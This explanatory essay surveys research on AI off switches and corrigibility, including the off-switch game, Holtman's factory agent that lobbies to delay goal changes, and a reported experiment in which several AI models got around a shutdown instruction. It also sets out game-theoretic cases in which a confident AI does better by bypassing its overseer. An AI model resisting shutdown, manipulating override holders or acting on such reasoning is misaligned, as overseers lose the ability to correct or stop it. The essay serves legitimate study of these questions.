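The main objection to these calculations is that an override is most valuable in emergencies nobody foresaw, and designers cannot estimate how likely those are or how much harm they would do. The F-16's designers did not know that it could settle into a deep stall, so any estimate they made of the harm from false blocks would have left that case out. If designers base the model's values on a list of known emergencies, they will tend to underestimate both K and the share of commands that are right, and so restrict inputs too much.

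Designers deciding whether to fit a hard limit are in effect weighing the harm from errors it would prevent against the harm from blocking an action needed in an unforeseen situation, even if they use no numbers. Some errors are also unforeseen. SpaceShipTwo's builder never analysed what would happen if a pilot unlocked the feather early, so it greatly underestimated the harm from wrong commands.

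The best approach is for the designer to calculate how common unforeseen needs would have to be to reverse the decision, then look for evidence that they are rarer. Suppose an interlock would prevent one disaster in every 100,000 flights, and that blocking a needed command would cause an equally bad one. The interlock is worthwhile unless crews need the blocked command more than once in 100,000 flights. If a fleet without the interlock has made two million flights and no crew has ever needed the command in the conditions where the interlock would block it, the true rate is probably below 3 in two million, or about 1 in 670,000. At any higher rate, there was at least a 95 percent chance that a case would have occurred by now.

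This puts a limit on the danger without anyone having to describe the emergency. But it works only for systems with long service records, and only if crews report when they needed the command. A new spacecraft has no such record. If wrongly blocking a command on one could be as deadly as an operator's error, an override that takes deliberate effort is a sensible precaution, even when the known cases do not justify it.

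### A robot that decides whether to defer

So far the designer has made the calculation in advance. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also studied machines that make it themselves each time they decide whether to let a person stop them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once, bypassing her off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

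Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with a chance of 0.6 and −10 with a chance of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she never errs, waiting is worth 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she errs at rate e, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The robot does better by waiting as long as e is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this result to any belief about the action's value and to different error rates for good and bad actions.

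When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. This gets harder to satisfy as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

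A robot that is certain of its judgment has no reason to defer to a person who might err. This is sometimes the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to fit the car with a big red off switch.

Their own analysis assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, which is kinder to the person than a fixed error rate. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is:

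σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's real value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain about the action's value, and less when its best guess strongly favors or opposes acting. If lightning triggered the off switch instead of a person, S would be zero and the robot would have no reason to preserve the switch.

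Designers should not make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that discounts good evidence about what people want is less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Asking also takes people's time, which the game ignores. In the first row of the table, waiting is worth 5 at an error rate of 10 percent, so the robot should not ask if the time it would take up is worth more than 3. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses when to use human oversight if the supply is limited.

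A more serious weakness is that the robot relies on its own estimate of how often people err. Suppose the operator errs 10 percent of the time but the robot's estimate is 50 percent. The robot acts at once, which is worth 2 on average, although waiting would have been worth 5. People most need an off switch when a machine's model of the world is wrong, but here the same wrong model determines whether the switch works. Industrial plants avoid this kind of shared failure by giving a trip its own sensors.

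### When the person knows less than the machine

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows the action's value, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

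| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. An assistant that shares the person's aims can therefore have a reason to bypass her even if she always reasons well.

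If it instead tells her which code it has, she can choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. They also find that limited communication can make the assistant defer less. Their result supports telling operators why the system has refused a command, since operators who can see the sensor readings are better placed to overrule them.

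Communication can also fail in the other direction. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. But it might mishear her answer, and with these figures, if the chance of that is above about 1.2 percent, it is better not to ask.

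Neth also points out that some decision rules lead an agent to avoid information. These include rules that give extra weight to the worst case, which designers might want for safety. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found that an AI system must be uncertain about what people want if it is to leave its off switch alone, even when people reason imperfectly. Neth's results show that this uncertainty is not sufficient.

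### An agent that accepts any authorised change

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) describes an agent that does not decide for itself when to defer to its operators. Authorised people can use an input terminal to replace the agent's goals or order it to switch off. The agent always pursues the goals they uploaded last.

Without further safeguards, the terminal gives the agent a reason to interfere with the people using it. In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build 10 cars in each. At first a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After six steps, people decide against petrol cars and upload goals that deduct 2 points for each one. The agent can delay the upload by building one car fewer and using the spare resources for lobbying. In simulations, an agent without further safeguards lobbied at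 every nonzero level of influence Holtman tried. With enough influence, it delayed the upload for all 25 steps.

Holtman's remedy is a balancing term, which compensates the agent for the points it expects to lose when its goals change. With 19 steps left, the agent expects 19 × 20 = 380 points under the old goals and 19 × 10 = 190 under the new ones, ignoring a discount that Holtman applies to later points. The balancing term adds the missing 190 when the goals change. The agent therefore expects 380 either way and gains nothing by lobbying, and it never lobbied in the simulations.

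The agent has to calculate this amount when the change happens. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a version of the factory in which the designers instead decided in advance how many points an electric car would be worth after the change. A value of 2 points stopped the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent lobbied to delay the change, and at 2.5 it lobbied to bring it forward.

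The agent does not judge whether a change is wise. If people later upload a change back to petrol cars, raising the risk of runaway global warming, it obeys that too. A robot in the off-switch game might refuse if it were confident enough that they were wrong. That would be an improvement if its estimate of human error were accurate, but a disaster otherwise. Designers who use Holtman's terminal can still guard against mistaken uploads, for example by requiring two people to approve each one, but that restriction belongs on the terminal rather than in the agent's judgement.

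The balancing term also leaves some dangers in place. The agent plans as though its goals will never change, so it might scrap machinery that only future goals would need. It might also take the terminal apart for spare parts or build other agents that have no terminal. Holtman reports that extra safety layers can reduce some of these risks but that others are much harder to deal with.

### Machines with goals of their own

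The off-switch game assumes a robot that already tries to serve people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is an unsolved problem, and proposes a method for making an agent accept changes to its goal, whatever that goal is.

An override can only hinder an agent that treats its goal as settled. Clark (*The Veto Variable*, 2026) argues that this is true even if the agent correctly values human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to harm people in general, but it might gain by manipulating the few who hold the override, because harm to them counts for little against benefits to everyone. Clark accepts that an agent has a reason to keep the override if it is unsure of its goal and trusts people to correct it.

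Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting a few innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about human preferences may comply. Thorstad also warns that some proposed remedies make agents perform considerably worse at their tasks.

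Tests on real systems partly support each side. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems, then told them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. The models had originally been told only to finish the problems, so unclear instructions probably caused some of the resistance. Nothing harmful depended on the result, so the experiment is limited evidence of how models would behave in dangerous situations.

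An agent that weighs a stop command against its other aims can always find a task important enough to justify disobeying. If the penalty for ignoring the command is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 is enough. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so designers have to give the stop command absolute priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of goals that guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. With absolute priority, the agent no longer weighs the stop command against its other aims, so it will also stop when the person is wrong. That tradeoff is worth making where stopping is nearly always safe, as in a chemical plant, but not for a driverless car in fast traffic.

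*The Law of Stop* also recommends permissions that limit what an AI system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and external safeguards that work without its cooperation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems, but a stop button that works only through the AI's own software would depend on that cooperation.
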